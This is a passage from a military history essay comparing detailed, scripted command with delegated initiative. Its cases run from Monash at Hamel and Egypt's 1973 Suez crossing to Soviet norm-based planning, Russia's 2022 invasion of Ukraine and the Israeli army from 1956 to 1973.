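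The attack began at ten past three in the morning and reached its final line, about two kilometres away, in 93 minutes. The Australian War Memorial reports that two-thirds of the artillery fired at German batteries, and that only three tanks broke down or suffered disabling damage. The Allies suffered about 1,400 casualties, and the Germans lost about 2,000 men, most of them prisoners. As The Strategist points out, Monash invented none of the methods, which the British had worked out in the battles of 1916 and 1917.

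Even here, part of the plan failed. Weapons and Warfare recounts that the tanks got lost at a strongpoint called Pear Trench, so the infantry had to take it without them, using light machine guns and grenades.

Monash also came close to disobeying an order. On the afternoon before the attack, Rawlinson told him that the American companies attached to his troops could not take part, because their commander, General John Pershing, objected. By Monash's account, he replied that the men were already moving up and that taking them out would leave dangerous gaps. He argued that the senior commander on the spot could set aside the order, which came from Haig, because Haig could not have known that obeying it meant abandoning the battle. Rawlinson agreed, provided nobody could reach Haig. Someone did reach him, and he let the plan stand. Rawlinson's condition is nearly the German rule on departing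 from orders. The episode also shows a drawback of close planning, since a change that would have been minor a week earlier could have wrecked the attack by then.

### El Alamein and the Allied guns

Bernard Montgomery, a British general who had been a staff officer in one of Plumer's corps in 1917, opened the battle of El Alamein in Egypt in a similar way on 23 October 1942. Nearly 900 guns fired to a timetable, and the infantry advanced behind the shellfire while engineers cleared lanes through the minefields for the tanks. By morning the infantry held many of their objectives, but most of the tanks were stuck in the lanes behind them. After three days Montgomery drew several divisions out of the line and prepared a new attack for 2 November, which broke the German defence. He won because he had enough reserves to make a second plan, although his later claims that the battle had gone to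 plan are fair for its aim and opening bombardment. His cautious pursuit let much of Rommel's remaining force escape.

The Allies still concentrated their artillery at high levels of command in 1944. In Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*, the British scholar Anthony King argues that this made Allied divisions less flexible than German ones and often less successful in single engagements, but made the Allies superior in campaigns that required massed force. He cites Kurt Meyer, an SS commander in Normandy, who was amazed that a Canadian division south of Caen stopped to wait for air and artillery support when the line ahead was open. Meyer was not a neutral witness, and he could not know what the Canadians knew. But the halt resembles the one at Messines, where the attack also stopped at the limit of its artillery support.

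Radio had made central control of the guns much less rigid by then. The British and Americans controlled their guns centrally but let a junior officer choose the target. A British artillery officer with the leading infantry could bring all 72 of a division's field guns onto one target within minutes. The French in 1940 also massed their guns under senior headquarters, but a request for fire had to pass up through each headquarters in turn.

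### Crossing the Suez Canal, October 1973

Egypt's attack across the Suez Canal is the fullest test of detailed orders, because the Egyptians knew their army was the weaker one. Israel had routed them in six days in 1967 and occupied the Sinai up to the canal. Gawrych (1996) recounts in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited success to restart diplomacy. In June 1971 Sadat told his generals to plan within their capabilities, even if that meant holding only "ten centimeters" of Sinai.

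Egypt's planners designed the operation around their weaknesses. The Israeli air force was much better than theirs, so the bridgeheads would reach only 12 to 15 kilometres beyond the canal, inside the roughly 20 kilometres that Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered. Because the Israelis relied on fast tank attacks with little infantry or artillery, the first Egyptian soldiers across would carry anti-tank missiles, pass the Israeli forts and lie in wait a kilometre inland. Israel had rehearsed its defensive plan, and according to Weapons and Warfare, the Egyptians had watched and knew where the tanks would go.

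The hardest problem was a sand rampart, 20 to 25 metres high, on the Israeli bank of the Suez Canal. Opening each gap for vehicles meant moving 1,500 cubic metres of sand, which took sixty men with explosives and a bulldozer five or six hours if undisturbed. In 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with pumps, and tests with British and German pumps cut the time to two hours. Israeli planners had expected it to take at least a day. The officer's idea shaped the plan because he suggested it two years before the crossing.

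In Directive 41, General Saad el-Shazly, the chief of staff, specified how the infantry divisions would cross and what they would carry. Units then practised their own part repeatedly. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Arabs at War* (2002) that Egypt's high command doubted its junior officers could improvise, so it had each man learn one task by rote. The drill also helped keep the war secret, because officers who already knew what to do could be told late. Battalion and company commanders learned of the war only the day before, and platoon commanders six hours before.

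Two engineers paddled each rubber boat across, then took it back for the next load. Twelve waves were to cross at fifteen-minute intervals and put 32,000 men on the far bank by dusk. Each unit, bridge, headquarters and piece of equipment had a fixed destination and time of arrival.

The attack began at five past two on 6 October. It went to schedule in the northern army's sector, where the engineers finished their bridges and ferries within nine hours. In the south, clay slowed the pumping and the work took more than sixteen hours. The chief engineer went there himself to deal with the problem. By dawn the Egyptians had about 50,000 men and 400 tanks across the canal.

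The Egyptians lost 280 men killed, 20 tanks and 15 aircraft on the first day of the 1973 Suez Canal crossing. Egyptian studies had forecast 17,000 casualties for the crossing, and the Soviets had forecast up to 35,000 over the first four days. Those forecasts include wounded men. If three or four men were wounded for each man killed, the first day's casualties were between 1,100 and 1,400, still less than a tenth of the lower forecast. In *Egipskie przygotowania do forsowania Kanału Sueskiego podczas wojny Jom Kippur*, the Polish scholar Przybyło calls the crossing a rare example of exceptionally successful preparation for war. Surprise also contributed to the success, since Israel had not yet mobilized its reserves.

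The Egyptians did worst where the same plan sent troops beyond their own cover. An amphibious brigade headed for the mountain passes in light tanks, met heavier Israeli tanks and retreated with severe losses. Commandos flown deep into Sinai by helicopter delayed Israeli reserves in places but, by an Israeli estimate, lost 1,100 of their 1,700 men.

### The attack of 14 October

After four days the Egyptians held their bridgeheads and had beaten off the Israeli counterattacks, but the plan left the next step open. The staff had trained to go on to the passes, about fifty kilometres from the canal, but Sadat, Shazly and the war minister, Ahmad Ismail, had never really meant to. On 9 October a group of senior officers urged an immediate advance and warned, correctly, that a halt would give Israel the initiative. Shazly was probably also right that the Israeli air force would destroy any column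 that left the missile cover.

Israel was driving the Syrians back, and after they begged for help, Sadat changed his mind on 12 October. Shazly and both army commanders objected, but won only a day's delay. On the 14th, four armoured brigades and one mechanized infantry brigade attacked across open ground, with the sun in their eyes, against Israelis in prepared positions. The Egyptians lost about 250 tanks, more than they had lost in the whole war until then. One brigade lost 60 of its 124 tanks in under eight hours.

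The evidence that the Egyptians could fight only from a script is mixed. More latitude for battalion commanders would not have saved the attack that followed the crossing, because the generals closest to the problem had judged it correctly and Sadat overruled them for political reasons. That attack also had two days of preparation, while the crossing had had years. When the Israelis crossed the canal on the night of 15 October, an Egyptian infantry division in their path fought stubbornly from its trenches without any timetable, and one Israeli brigade lost more than half its tanks in twelve hours.

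But the Egyptians had sent much of their armoured reserve to the east bank for the failed offensive and could not contain the Israelis on the west bank. The Israelis surrounded Egypt's Third Army before the fighting stopped. Sadat still got most of what he wanted, since the war led to negotiations and eventually to the return of Sinai.

### Conditions for a successful script

In the successful attacks, the front had not moved for months or years, so headquarters could study the ground and the defences in detail. For the first few hours, headquarters therefore often knew more than the men in the boats or behind the barrage, and in that situation the argument from friction stops favouring delegation. The objectives lay within range of the guns or missiles that protected the attackers. The units also depended so heavily on one another that a clever departure from the plan by one could have hurt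 the rest.

Modest training explains why an army might need a script better than it explains why a script works, though it is often added to this list. Monash's Australians were among the most experienced infantry on the Western Front, and they gained as much from the timetable as Egypt's conscripts did.

When their timetables ended, Plumer's army stopped, Montgomery had to plan again, and Sadat's generals had to choose between halting, which was bad, and advancing, which was worse. Hamel is a partial exception. On the afternoon of the battle Monash ordered his divisions to start vigorous patrolling, and over the next few nights small parties took several hundred more yards of ground with few losses. The enemy there was weak and shaken, and the gains were small, but within a day the same troops had gone from following a plan they could not alter to competing in raids.

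The same approach did not always succeed. Plumer won three more limited attacks near Ypres in September and early October 1917, using the same kind of barrage and leaving six to eight days between attacks. Then heavy rain set in, but Haig continued the offensive. The army had three days to prepare for the attack on Passchendaele on 12 October. Guns sank in the mud or never arrived, the barrage was thin, and the wire in front of the New Zealand Division was largely uncut. The division lost about 2,700 men and gained almost no ground.

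When the attack at Passchendaele was planned for 12 October 1917, the ground was known, the objectives were limited, and the troops had just succeeded with the same method. But the attack no longer had the artillery support that the script assumed, and several people knew it. The New Zealanders' artillery commander warned that he could not support the attack properly. Monash, commanding the neighbouring division, asked for a day's postponement, and his superiors refused. A tightly scripted operation gives the men carrying it out few ways to compensate for a false assumption, so it needs a commander who will listen to such warnings and call it off.

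The raid on Dieppe in August 1942 failed even though the Canadians had rehearsed it and meant to stay only a few hours. The planners had missed guns hidden in the cliffs and had decided against a heavy bombardment. About 3,400 of the 5,000 Canadians became casualties.

### The case against extreme decentralization

In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, the American officer Lythgoe (2020) uses cases like these against colleagues who want to push every decision as far down as possible, arguing that they have misread the German example. At Sedan in 1940, the orders for the river crossing included a table that matched artillery fire to each stage of the attack, and Guderian's staff then had to rush tanks over the river to protect a division that had pushed ahead on its own. Lythgoe also points out that Israeli brigades fought almost independently in 1956 and often fired on one another, but did far better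 in 1967 under closer control by division and corps commanders.

The Israeli comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground on the first day of the 1967 war. That would have helped Israel's army under any system of command.

Lythgoe's argument about commander's intent is stronger. Subordinates understand the plan in the same way because they share a forecast of how the battle will look. As events depart from the forecast, each of them revises it from what he can see, and their actions stop fitting together unless someone updates the shared forecast. This happened to Kluck and Bülow before the Marne. Lythgoe says detailed controls go out of date for the same reason, so he does not favor them in every case. The U.S. Army already tells commanders to adjust control to the situation. He wants them to loosen it as soon as the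 need for tight control passes, and to use subordinates' reports to decide when to tighten it again.

Extra controls made up for the Egyptian high command's lack of trust in its subordinates, at least for the few days that the plan covered, so Lythgoe goes too far in claiming that they cannot. His remedy also assumes that subordinates can use latitude as soon as they get it. The Australians who patrolled beyond Hamel had spent years fighting in small groups. A commander who wants to loosen control after a scripted attack also has to train his officers for that, which takes much longer than rehearsing the attack.

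## How has centralized command served Soviet and Russian forces?

Soviet planners did not expect most junior officers to use latitude well. They drilled battalions in a few simple manoeuvres, left larger decisions to generals, and connected the two with norms. A norm is a tabulated figure for how fast a unit moves, how wide a front it attacks on, how long it takes to get ready or how many shells a task needs. With enough of these figures, a staff can compute much of its plan.

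### Planning by norms

*Norms and the Red God of War*, McCarty's 1990 study for the U.S. Army's staff college, reprints artillery norms from a book by Chris Bellamy. To suppress an enemy battery within ten kilometres, 152 mm guns had to fire 180 rounds if it was towed and 290 if it was self-propelled. Suppressing a battery meant destroying about 30 per cent of it, leaving it temporarily unable to fight.

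Suppose a division must suppress six batteries before it attacks, four towed and two self-propelled. At 180 rounds for each towed battery and 290 for each self-propelled one, it needs 4 × 180 + 2 × 290 = 1,300 rounds. If each gun can keep up two rounds a minute and the timetable allows eighteen minutes, each gun fires 36 rounds, so the division needs just over 36 guns, or two battalions of eighteen. With only one battalion, the shelling would take 36 minutes and the infantry would have to start later. A young staff officer can work this out quickly, and any other staff in the army would get the same answer.

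According to McCarty, Soviet gunners with only 70 per cent of the shells they needed would fire 70 per cent of the norm, or 910 rounds in this case. American gunners had similar tables but treated them as advice, which the officer in charge could change or reject. With 910 rounds, an American might properly suppress both self-propelled batteries and one towed battery, which takes 760 rounds in all, and ignore the other three. That works better if he picks the right three, but he cannot learn from the table which those are.

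Soviet staffs also used calculation to compare whole armies. In an example from an article translated by the CIA (1976), one side has twice as many tanks and mortars as the other but a third of the heavy artillery and less than half the anti-tank missiles. The writer says that nobody can tell which side is stronger without a further calculation that also allows for differences in range, armour and rate of fire. As in Dupuy's model, the result depends on the weight someone has assigned to each weapon.

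Other formulas dealt with time. One, in an article that the CIA (1974) translated, estimates how much sooner one side can open fire as two forces approach each other. A side whose weapons reach ten kilometres further gains fifteen minutes if the forces are closing at 40 kilometres an hour, before allowing for the time each side needs to deploy. *Principles of a Modern Offensive Operation of a Front* (Glebov, 1970) gave planned depths and rates of movement for a front, the Soviet term for a group of armies. By the mid-1970s Soviet staffs could use several hundred methods of calculation, according to another article that the CIA (1976) translated.

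The purpose of all this was speed. TRADOC's *Heavy Opposing Force (OPFOR) Operational Art Handbook* (1994) is an American manual, based partly on Soviet forces, for units that play the enemy in exercises. In the handbook, planners add up the time they need to gather information, decide, pass on orders and act. The total must be less than the time the enemy needs to respond. Lafontaine's counterattack at Sedan failed this test. A staff with reliable time norms can apply the test before issuing an order and drop a plan that will take too long.

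### Drill below and choice above

Norms suited the officers who used them. McCarty reports that more than 60 per cent of Soviet motorized rifle battalion commanders were captains under thirty, while a NATO officer usually took over a battalion in his late thirties. With norms, a Soviet captain didn't have to invent a plan, and if he failed, he could defend himself by showing that he had followed them. That protection also gave him a reason to keep following a norm that wasn't working.

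Lester Grau and Charles Bartles, American specialists on the Russian army, describe a similar arrangement in *The Russian Way of War* (2016). A Russian battalion commander chooses from a short list of drills that his troops already know, so he can give orders faster than a Western staff that designs each attack afresh. The drills are simple, and an enemy can learn to recognize them. But their predictability gives senior commanders more freedom, because a general who knows how long each regiment will take to deploy and attack can plan his own manoeuvre around it.

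Soviet doctrine expected senior commanders to use that freedom. TRADOC lists initiative among the principles of its Soviet-style army, and that army's preferred way of planning under time pressure depends on it. In this method, called parallel planning, a commander sends out an outline as soon as he understands his own task, and his subordinates start work on incomplete information. In sequential planning, each headquarters finishes its plan before the next one down begins. Parallel planning is much faster, but TRADOC says many officers preferred sequential planning because they were reluctant to use initiative. That reluctance may have come from serving as junior officers in an army that discouraged initiative at their level.

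### From Kiev to Minsk

The Red Army had the outlines of this system before the German invasion. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky put norms into its field regulations in 1929. He and others also developed a theory of deep operations, in which artillery and infantry open a gap and armoured forces drive through it far into the enemy's rear. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937 and removed tens of thousands of other officers in the purge that followed.

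Germany attacked in June 1941, and its tanks surrounded most of the troops under Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the front in Belorussia. Stalin had him shot that July. By mid-September the Germans were also surrounding General Mikhail Kirponos's troops around Kiev, where Stalin had forbidden him to retreat. On 16 September Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, Kirponos's immediate superior, sent him an oral order to break out. Kirponos asked Moscow to confirm it, and the answer reached him shortly before midnight on the 17th. He died trying to escape, and the Germans claimed to have taken about 665,000 prisoners.

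The German rule on departing from orders would have allowed Kirponos to retreat, because the situation had fundamentally changed. But after what had happened to Pavlov, any Soviet general who retreated on a spoken order was risking his life, so Kirponos's delay is as much evidence about punishment as about orders. The disasters of 1941 also happened because Stalin had ignored warnings of the attack, many units were short of men and trucks, and the tank corps had few radios.

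Stalin gave his generals more freedom from 1942. That October he ended the commissars' power to share command with military officers, and he began to listen to his front commanders and General Staff. Konstantin Rokossovsky recalled that in May 1944 he proposed two main attacks around the swamps near Bobruisk instead of the single attack doctrine favoured. Stalin twice sent him out of the room to reconsider, then gave way. Georgy Zhukov, Stalin's deputy, later denied the dispute had happened, but Rokossovsky did attack on both sides of the swamps. The offensive, Operation Bagration, began in late June and reached Minsk, about 200 kilometres away, on 3 July. It destroyed most of the German army group in Belorussia.

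For officers below the rank of general, attacks were as scripted as before. McCarty cites the offensive from the Vistula in January 1945, when Zhukov had 7,600 guns and mortars on a 33-kilometre breakthrough sector, or about one every four metres. Zhukov reported that a 25-minute bombardment almost completely destroyed some German companies in the forward trenches.

The Soviet army's improvement between 1941 and 1944 fits the theory that lower units should follow drills while senior commanders have freedom, since the generals gained latitude and the battalions mostly did not. But by 1944 the Soviets also had far more guns, tanks and trucks, many of the trucks American, and Hitler was ordering his troops to hold their positions even when that meant being surrounded. Soviet losses were also very high, with about 180,000 dead and missing in Operation Bagration alone, according to Soviet figures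 published after the Cold War.

After 1945 the Soviet army refined its norms for a war against NATO that it never fought. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, it fought small groups of guerrillas in mountains. Grau translated a Soviet staff college's collection of small actions from that war as *The Bear Went Over the Mountain* (1996). He concluded that drills meant for large forces on the plains of Europe suited Afghanistan badly. Airborne and reconnaissance troops adapted best, partly because their junior leaders had more practice making their own decisions.

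### The invasion of February 2022

Russia kept its plan for the invasion of Ukraine far too secret for a norm-based plan. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) gave the fullest early account in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Two of them took part in Ukrainian decisions during the war. They drew on Ukrainian General Staff data they could not publish, and they describe the report as testimony rather than scholarship.

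By their account, a very small group of officials drew up the plan. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand, and most units got their orders within the last 24 hours. The secrecy helped Russia gain a 12 to 1 advantage in troops north of Kyiv, but those troops crossed the border short of fuel, food, maps and working radio links. By the time orders reached the battalions, the detailed plan had been reduced to instructions to reach certain places by certain times, travelling in road column and bypassing any resistance. Many soldiers drove into towns with their weapons unloaded.

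On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airfield, just outside Kyiv, in two waves of ten helicopters. Ukrainian missiles shot down two helicopters in the first wave. Ukrainian artillery then shelled the troops on the ground, and a mechanized counterattack drove them off the airfield. Russian ground forces took Hostomel the next day, but the runway was too badly damaged for transport aircraft to bring in the planned reinforcements. The paratroopers could not have saved the operation by using more initiative, because they landed within range of Ukrainian guns. The plan was at fault because it had no alternative if the airfield was unusable.

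The Russian columns that advanced on Kyiv in 2022 are evidence of how centralized command performed. Units with old maps took the same roads, became mixed up and blocked the junctions, and satellites photographed a line of vehicles some sixty kilometres long. Ukrainian troops raised the water level of the small river Irpin by half a metre or more, making it a serious obstacle, and two Ukrainian artillery brigades shelled the Russians throughout March. Most of the Russian radio traffic between brigades and battalions that month concerned where units were, and only 10 to 20 per cent concerned the fighting. Units referred questions upwards and waited. Headquarters did not know where their battalions were, and they sent fresh units down the roads the Ukrainians were already shelling.

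Senior officers went forward to find out what was happening, which had reduced the confusion by the end of March but also put them in danger. Ukraine claimed to have killed about a dozen Russian generals by the summer of 2022. Russian media later reported that at least one of them was alive, but Russian sources confirmed several of the deaths, including that of Major General Andrei Sukhovetsky in the first week. Generals in many armies have gone forward in a crisis, as Guderian did at Sedan, but the Russian generals had more need to because their radios were unreliable and few of their subordinates could sort out a stalled column.

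In a Western army, sergeants would have done much of that work. Russia relied on conscripts and short-contract soldiers and had no career structure that kept experienced men as junior leaders. When officers died, headquarters promoted the surviving company leaders to fill gaps in battalion staffs, which left nobody in the companies who knew how to run them.

The invasion force consisted of battalion tactical groups, which commanders put together for each operation by attaching tanks, artillery and other arms to a battalion. Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that about half the members of a typical group, commanders included, first met when it formed. The groups also varied in size. Of two that fought near each other in April 2022, one had about 400 soldiers and six tanks, and the other had about 800 soldiers and fourteen tanks. Senior headquarters nevertheless seem to have treated all the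 groups as equivalent when they assigned tasks. Planning by norms requires battalions that are roughly alike, and the army had kept the practice without having such battalions.

### How much of the failure came from the command method?

Russia's planners were badly wrong to expect that Ukraine's leaders would flee or be captured and that most of the population would stay passive. A timetable that the Ukrainians captured from the 1st Guards Tank Army had it mopping up scattered units by the tenth day, which no style of orders could have made realistic. Zabrodskyi and colleagues nonetheless think the intelligence service's misjudgement of Ukrainian society mattered much less than the lack of any sign that anyone had asked what to do if it was wrong. That part of the failure was due to the command method, because the officers who could have found the flaws in the plan did not know it existed.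 Monash, by contrast, let his officers argue over the plan for Hamel.

Russia also attacked with too few troops for so many lines of advance. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee argued in *Not Built for Purpose* (June 2022) that the army's peacetime structure left its units short of infantry because the government had not ordered the mobilization needed to fill them. This shortage explains a good deal in the south and around Kharkiv, but less north of Kyiv, where the Russians heavily outnumbered the Ukrainians and had crowded onto too few roads to use their numbers. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* adds supply problems and low readiness, which would have slowed a well-commanded army too.

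Mariupol is the most useful comparison, because the same army fought there in the same weeks. The Russians expected hard resistance, and their tactical commanders knew that the aim was to take the city. After heavy early losses, they formed assault groups of tanks and infantry, found the boundaries between the Ukrainian units and split the defence along them. They also had heavy bombers and a great deal of artillery, and the defenders were cut off far behind the front, so better briefing does not fully explain their success. But Zabrodskyi and colleagues conclude that Russian tactical commanders elsewhere were capable of initiative, and that they mainly lacked any explanation of what their superiors wanted.

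The attack on Kyiv was therefore a poor example of detailed orders. The Egyptian planners of 1973 also told their battalions about the attack late, but those battalions had rehearsed their part for years. The Russian units had not rehearsed theirs, nor had they been given a purpose that would have let them improvise, and their superiors lost touch with them once things went wrong. Samuels calls this combination Detached Control.

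Some of the rigidity continued after the surprise had passed. Near Mykolaiv, Russian units with orders to go round centres of resistance kept trying to do so for weeks after they met a defended city, which thinned out their forces and exposed a flank. Russian gunners shelled targets in the order the reports came in, so they sometimes hit a unit's old position before its new one. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe Russian units as inventive in carrying out a task but unwilling to question the task itself until someone countermanded it.

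The method worked better in the Donbas that spring, where the aims were limited and the front was narrow. By June the Russians were firing ten times as many shells as the Ukrainians, sometimes 6,000 a day at a single Ukrainian company position. They advanced slowly until Ukraine received American rocket launchers that could hit the depots holding the shells. Planning by quantities of ammunition meant stockpiling it, and the depots near the railheads were easy to find.

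### Ukraine's local initiative and its limits

Ukraine's professional soldiers had expected this war since 2014. Platoon leaders had spent months looking at Russian positions in the Donbas and planning among themselves how to defeat them. In February 2022, when Russian columns drove past Ukrainian units and cut them off from their headquarters, the units knew what to do without orders. Crews of the 1st Tank Brigade near Chernihiv fought in the woods at ranges of 100 to 200 metres, where the Russians could not use their greater numbers.

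Ukrainian soldiers' initiative was less useful where many units had to work together. The Territorial Defence Forces, volunteers whom Ukraine had brought under one command only in January 2022, sometimes got in the way because nobody had fitted them into the chain of command. At Mariupol the army, navy and territorial troops had divided the city badly, and the Russians attacked where the defenders' sectors met. That summer, Watling and Reynolds called in *Ukraine at War* for staff and junior-leader training so that Ukraine could coordinate larger attacks. In early 2024, Franz-Stefan Gady and Kofman reported in the journal *Survival* that a Ukrainian brigade on the offensive usually sent forward only a company or two at a time.

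Ukrainian officers have also complained publicly about commanders who behave like Soviet ones. In June 2024 Bohdan Krotevych, chief of staff of the Azov Brigade, accused a senior general, Yurii Sodol, of causing more Ukrainian deaths than any Russian general had. President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced Sodol the same day. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, asked to leave his post and wrote of stupid tasks and pointless losses in Russia's Kursk region. Both officers were involved in the disputes they described, and two complaints don't show how common the problem is. Part of the rigidity may also be political. After Ukrainians discovered that civilians had been murdered in towns Russia had held near Kyiv, the government found it very hard to accept giving up any settlement, even where a retreat would have led to heavier Russian losses.

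In February 2025 Ukraine's army announced that it would put its brigades under permanent corps headquarters. Until then, temporary headquarters had often commanded unfamiliar brigades and moved single battalions from one sector to another. Commanders can hardly trust units they have only just met, and Russia's improvised battalion groups had had the same problem.

### Small groups and live video

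The Russians largely abandoned the battalion tactical group. According to Watling and Reynolds's *Meatgrinder* (2023), they sorted their infantry by quality. Expendable troops, many of them convicts or men from occupied Ukraine, went forward in groups of two to five to make the Ukrainians reveal their positions, and better-trained assault troops attacked the weak points this exposed. The Wagner mercenary company had used a version of this at Bakhmut. According to a Ukrainian intelligence assessment from December 2022, obtained by CNN, Wagner sent out groups of about a dozen men or fewer, directed them with live drone video, and shot men who withdrew without permission.

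By 2025 the groups had become even smaller, because drones could find and hit almost any vehicle near the front. Two or three soldiers at a time walked or rode motorcycles through gaps in a thinly held Ukrainian line, hid, and waited for others to join them. In August 2025 such groups got more than ten kilometres past the front near Dobropillia before Ukraine sent reserves to stop them. In late October the Ukrainian General Staff said that about 200 Russian soldiers had slipped into the city of Pokrovsk.

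These attacks look like those of the German stormtroops of 1918, but the soldiers usually have much less to decide. Many have had only a few weeks' training. They head for a point marked on a map while an officer watches through a drone and corrects them by radio. The Russians have dispersed their infantry without giving it much latitude, as von Bülow wanted the German army to do in 1906.

On both sides, drones have weakened the usual reason for leaving decisions to the soldiers at the front, because a brigade commander in a cellar can now see the far side of a tree line better than the soldiers lying in front of it. He can warn three men about a machine gun they cannot see, and he often should. But the picture doesn't show him how tired they are or whether they still have ammunition, and the link often fails. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the two sides lost about 90 per cent of their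 drones in the first months of the war, many of them to jamming. When the link fails, a team that has always followed instructions from above has to manage without them in combat.

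## What became of the Israeli army's reliance on initiative after 1967?

For its first quarter-century, the Israeli army, unlike the Russian columns outside Kyiv, had plenty of junior officers who acted without waiting for instructions. By the end of the 2006 war in Lebanon, several of its generals doubted that it still did.

### Officers from the ranks

The Israeli army grew out of militias that had trained and fought in secret under British rule, and it took shape during the 1948 war. The retired brigadier general Gideon Avidor (2021), in *Mission Command in the Israel Defense Forces*, traces the army's way of commanding to these origins. Most armies choose their officers before they enlist, but in Israel every officer begins as a private. The army picks squad leaders from the best soldiers and officer cadets from the best squad leaders, so a lieutenant has already done the jobs he assigns.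 The General Staff also based much of its doctrine on what had worked in the field.

Most Israeli soldiers were reservists, and the economy could not spare them for long, so wars had to be short. Moshe Dayan, chief of staff from 1953 to 1958, wrote that he could show an Israeli commander the Suez Canal on a map, give him a route and forty-eight hours, and tell him not to ask for more men.

Analysts later called the system "optional control". Senior officers followed the fighting by radio, often from close behind it, and stepped in only when they saw a reason to. The Israeli scholar Eitan Shamir, in *The rise and decline of ‘optional control’ in the IDF* (2017), treats it as Israel's version of mission command.

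### The Mitla Pass, 1956

Israel opened its war against Egypt on 29 October 1956 by dropping a paratroop battalion near the eastern end of the Mitla Pass, in Sinai. Colonel Ariel Sharon drove the rest of the brigade across the desert to join it and asked to take the pass. His superiors refused, but on 31 October they let him send a patrol, provided it avoided a serious fight. Sharon sent a much larger force. Egyptians fired on it from caves in the walls of the pass, and the brigade fought until evening to get it out. In all, 38 Israelis were killed and about 120 were wounded. The brigade then left the pass, which the Israelis did not need.

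Sharon could not have worked out from the purpose of his orders that the pass was useless. Dayan had put the paratroopers there to look like a threat to the canal, giving Britain and France the pretext for intervening that they had secretly arranged with Israel. Few officers knew of the agreement. When a superior cannot explain the purpose, subordinates have only the limits he sets to guide them, and Sharon treated his limit as an obstacle. The German rule on departing from orders did not justify his action either, since he was in contact with his superiors and had already asked for permission.

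Dayan was more forgiving. He wrote in his campaign diary that his real complaint was that the paratroopers had called the operation a patrol to satisfy the General Staff. He thought doing less than the task required was far worse than doing more. In the same war, the head of Southern Command sent an armoured brigade into Sinai a day earlier than Dayan had allowed. Dayan was angry, but the brigade did well, and he concluded that he would rather restrain a noble stallion than prod a reluctant mule.

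The army's preference for initiative makes sense if it fears passivity most. But it taught ambitious officers that a superior would forgive them for going too far. Sharon's career stalled for a few years, but in 1967 he commanded a division. According to *Management of Military Operations* in Israel Defense, Israelis used to accept and even praise front-line initiative that changed strategic aims, but such initiative is extremely dangerous today.

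### Sinai, 1967

On 5 June 1967 three Israeli divisions attacked the Egyptian army in Sinai. Sharon's division faced the hardest position, at Umm Katef, and he planned that night's attack in as much detail as Monash had planned Hamel. Helicopters landed paratroopers among the Egyptian guns while infantry entered the trenches from the flank and tanks fired from the front. The infantry carried coloured lights so that the tanks would not shoot them.

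Latitude mattered more from the second day, when the Egyptian high command ordered a general retreat. Southern Command told its divisions to reach the mountain passes before the Egyptians and let them decide how. One small group of tanks blocked the road at the Mitla Pass, even though some of them had run out of fuel and arrived under tow. The army had reorganized its supply for this kind of advance. Each division or brigade sent fuel and ammunition forward to its own battalions, so a battalion commander who saw an opening could use it without first applying to a distant depot.

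Israel won in six days, helped by control of the air from the first morning and by the three weeks its reservists had spent training in the desert while politicians negotiated. But many Israelis credited boldness, and concluded that fast tanks under daring officers would beat any Egyptian force.

### The counterattack of 8 October 1973

Egypt crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973, following a plan it had long rehearsed. Shmuel Gonen, who had led a brigade in 1967, now headed Israel's Southern Command. His two main division commanders, Sharon and Avraham Adan, had both been senior to him, and Sharon had held Gonen's post until that summer. According to *The Effect of Venomous Relationships and Problematic Orders*, a chapter on the first days of the war, Gonen and the chief of staff, David Elazar, had not agreed whether the defensive plan called for one tank brigade at the canal or two.

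On the evening of 7 October Elazar flew to Sinai and set a cautious plan for the next day. Gonen then changed it several times.

| When | The order | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October, evening | Elazar: Adan attacks southwards, at least three kilometres from the canal. Sharon waits in reserve. Nobody crosses the canal or approaches the besieged Israeli forts. | Sharon arrived after the meeting had ended |
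| After midnight | Gonen: Adan should approach the forts and prepare to cross the canal | Contradicted two of Elazar's limits |
| 07:53 | Gonen: one of Adan's brigades stays behind in the north | Left Adan two battalions of 25 tanks each to start with |
| 10:40 | Gonen: Adan crosses the canal, and Sharon drives south | Uncovered Adan's flank |

Elazar approved the last change while in a cabinet meeting. An assistant relayed messages to him, interrupting him at least five times in an hour, and he never spoke to Gonen himself. Southern Command had just reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse.

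Adan's leading brigade had meanwhile taken the wrong road, too far east to meet the Egyptians, and had to turn and attack them from the front. At eleven o'clock one battalion charged towards the canal with no air support and almost no artillery, and lost 18 of its 25 tanks within minutes. Two more battalions tried at half past one. They belonged to different brigades and had no radio link with each other, so one watched while the other drove into the Egyptian position and also lost 18 of its 25 tanks. Adan had asked for one of Sharon's battalions to cover his flank. Gonen agreed, but Sharon refused to send it.

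Israeli commanders showed plenty of initiative on 8 October. Gonen rewrote his superior's plan, Sharon ignored Gonen, and the battalion commanders attacked with great courage on very little information. But they lacked an intent that stayed the same for a whole morning. Adan later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine", meaning the belief that they had to attack at once and carry the war to the enemy's side.

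A week later Sharon's division crossed the canal by night, at a place he had prepared before the war. Small Wars Journal calls command on the Sinai front up to the crossing a textbook case of mission command, with clear intent from above and discipline from Sharon. The crossing was bold and it turned the war, but the description does not fit 8 October. By the time of the crossing, Elazar had also sent a former chief of staff, Chaim Bar-Lev, to take charge above Gonen.

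### Two decades of policing

The army's last large war of manoeuvre was the invasion of Lebanon in 1982. From December 1987, when a Palestinian uprising began in the West Bank and Gaza, its main work was policing. Avi Kober, in *The Israel defense forces in the Second Lebanon War* (2008), describes how this work changed the army's habits, as soldiers faced weaker opponents on familiar ground and had excellent intelligence. Major General Yoram Yair, who investigated one division's performance after 2006, told an interviewer that commanders in the territories preferred killing one enemy with no loss to killing three and losing one man, which was reasonable when they could go after the other two the following week.

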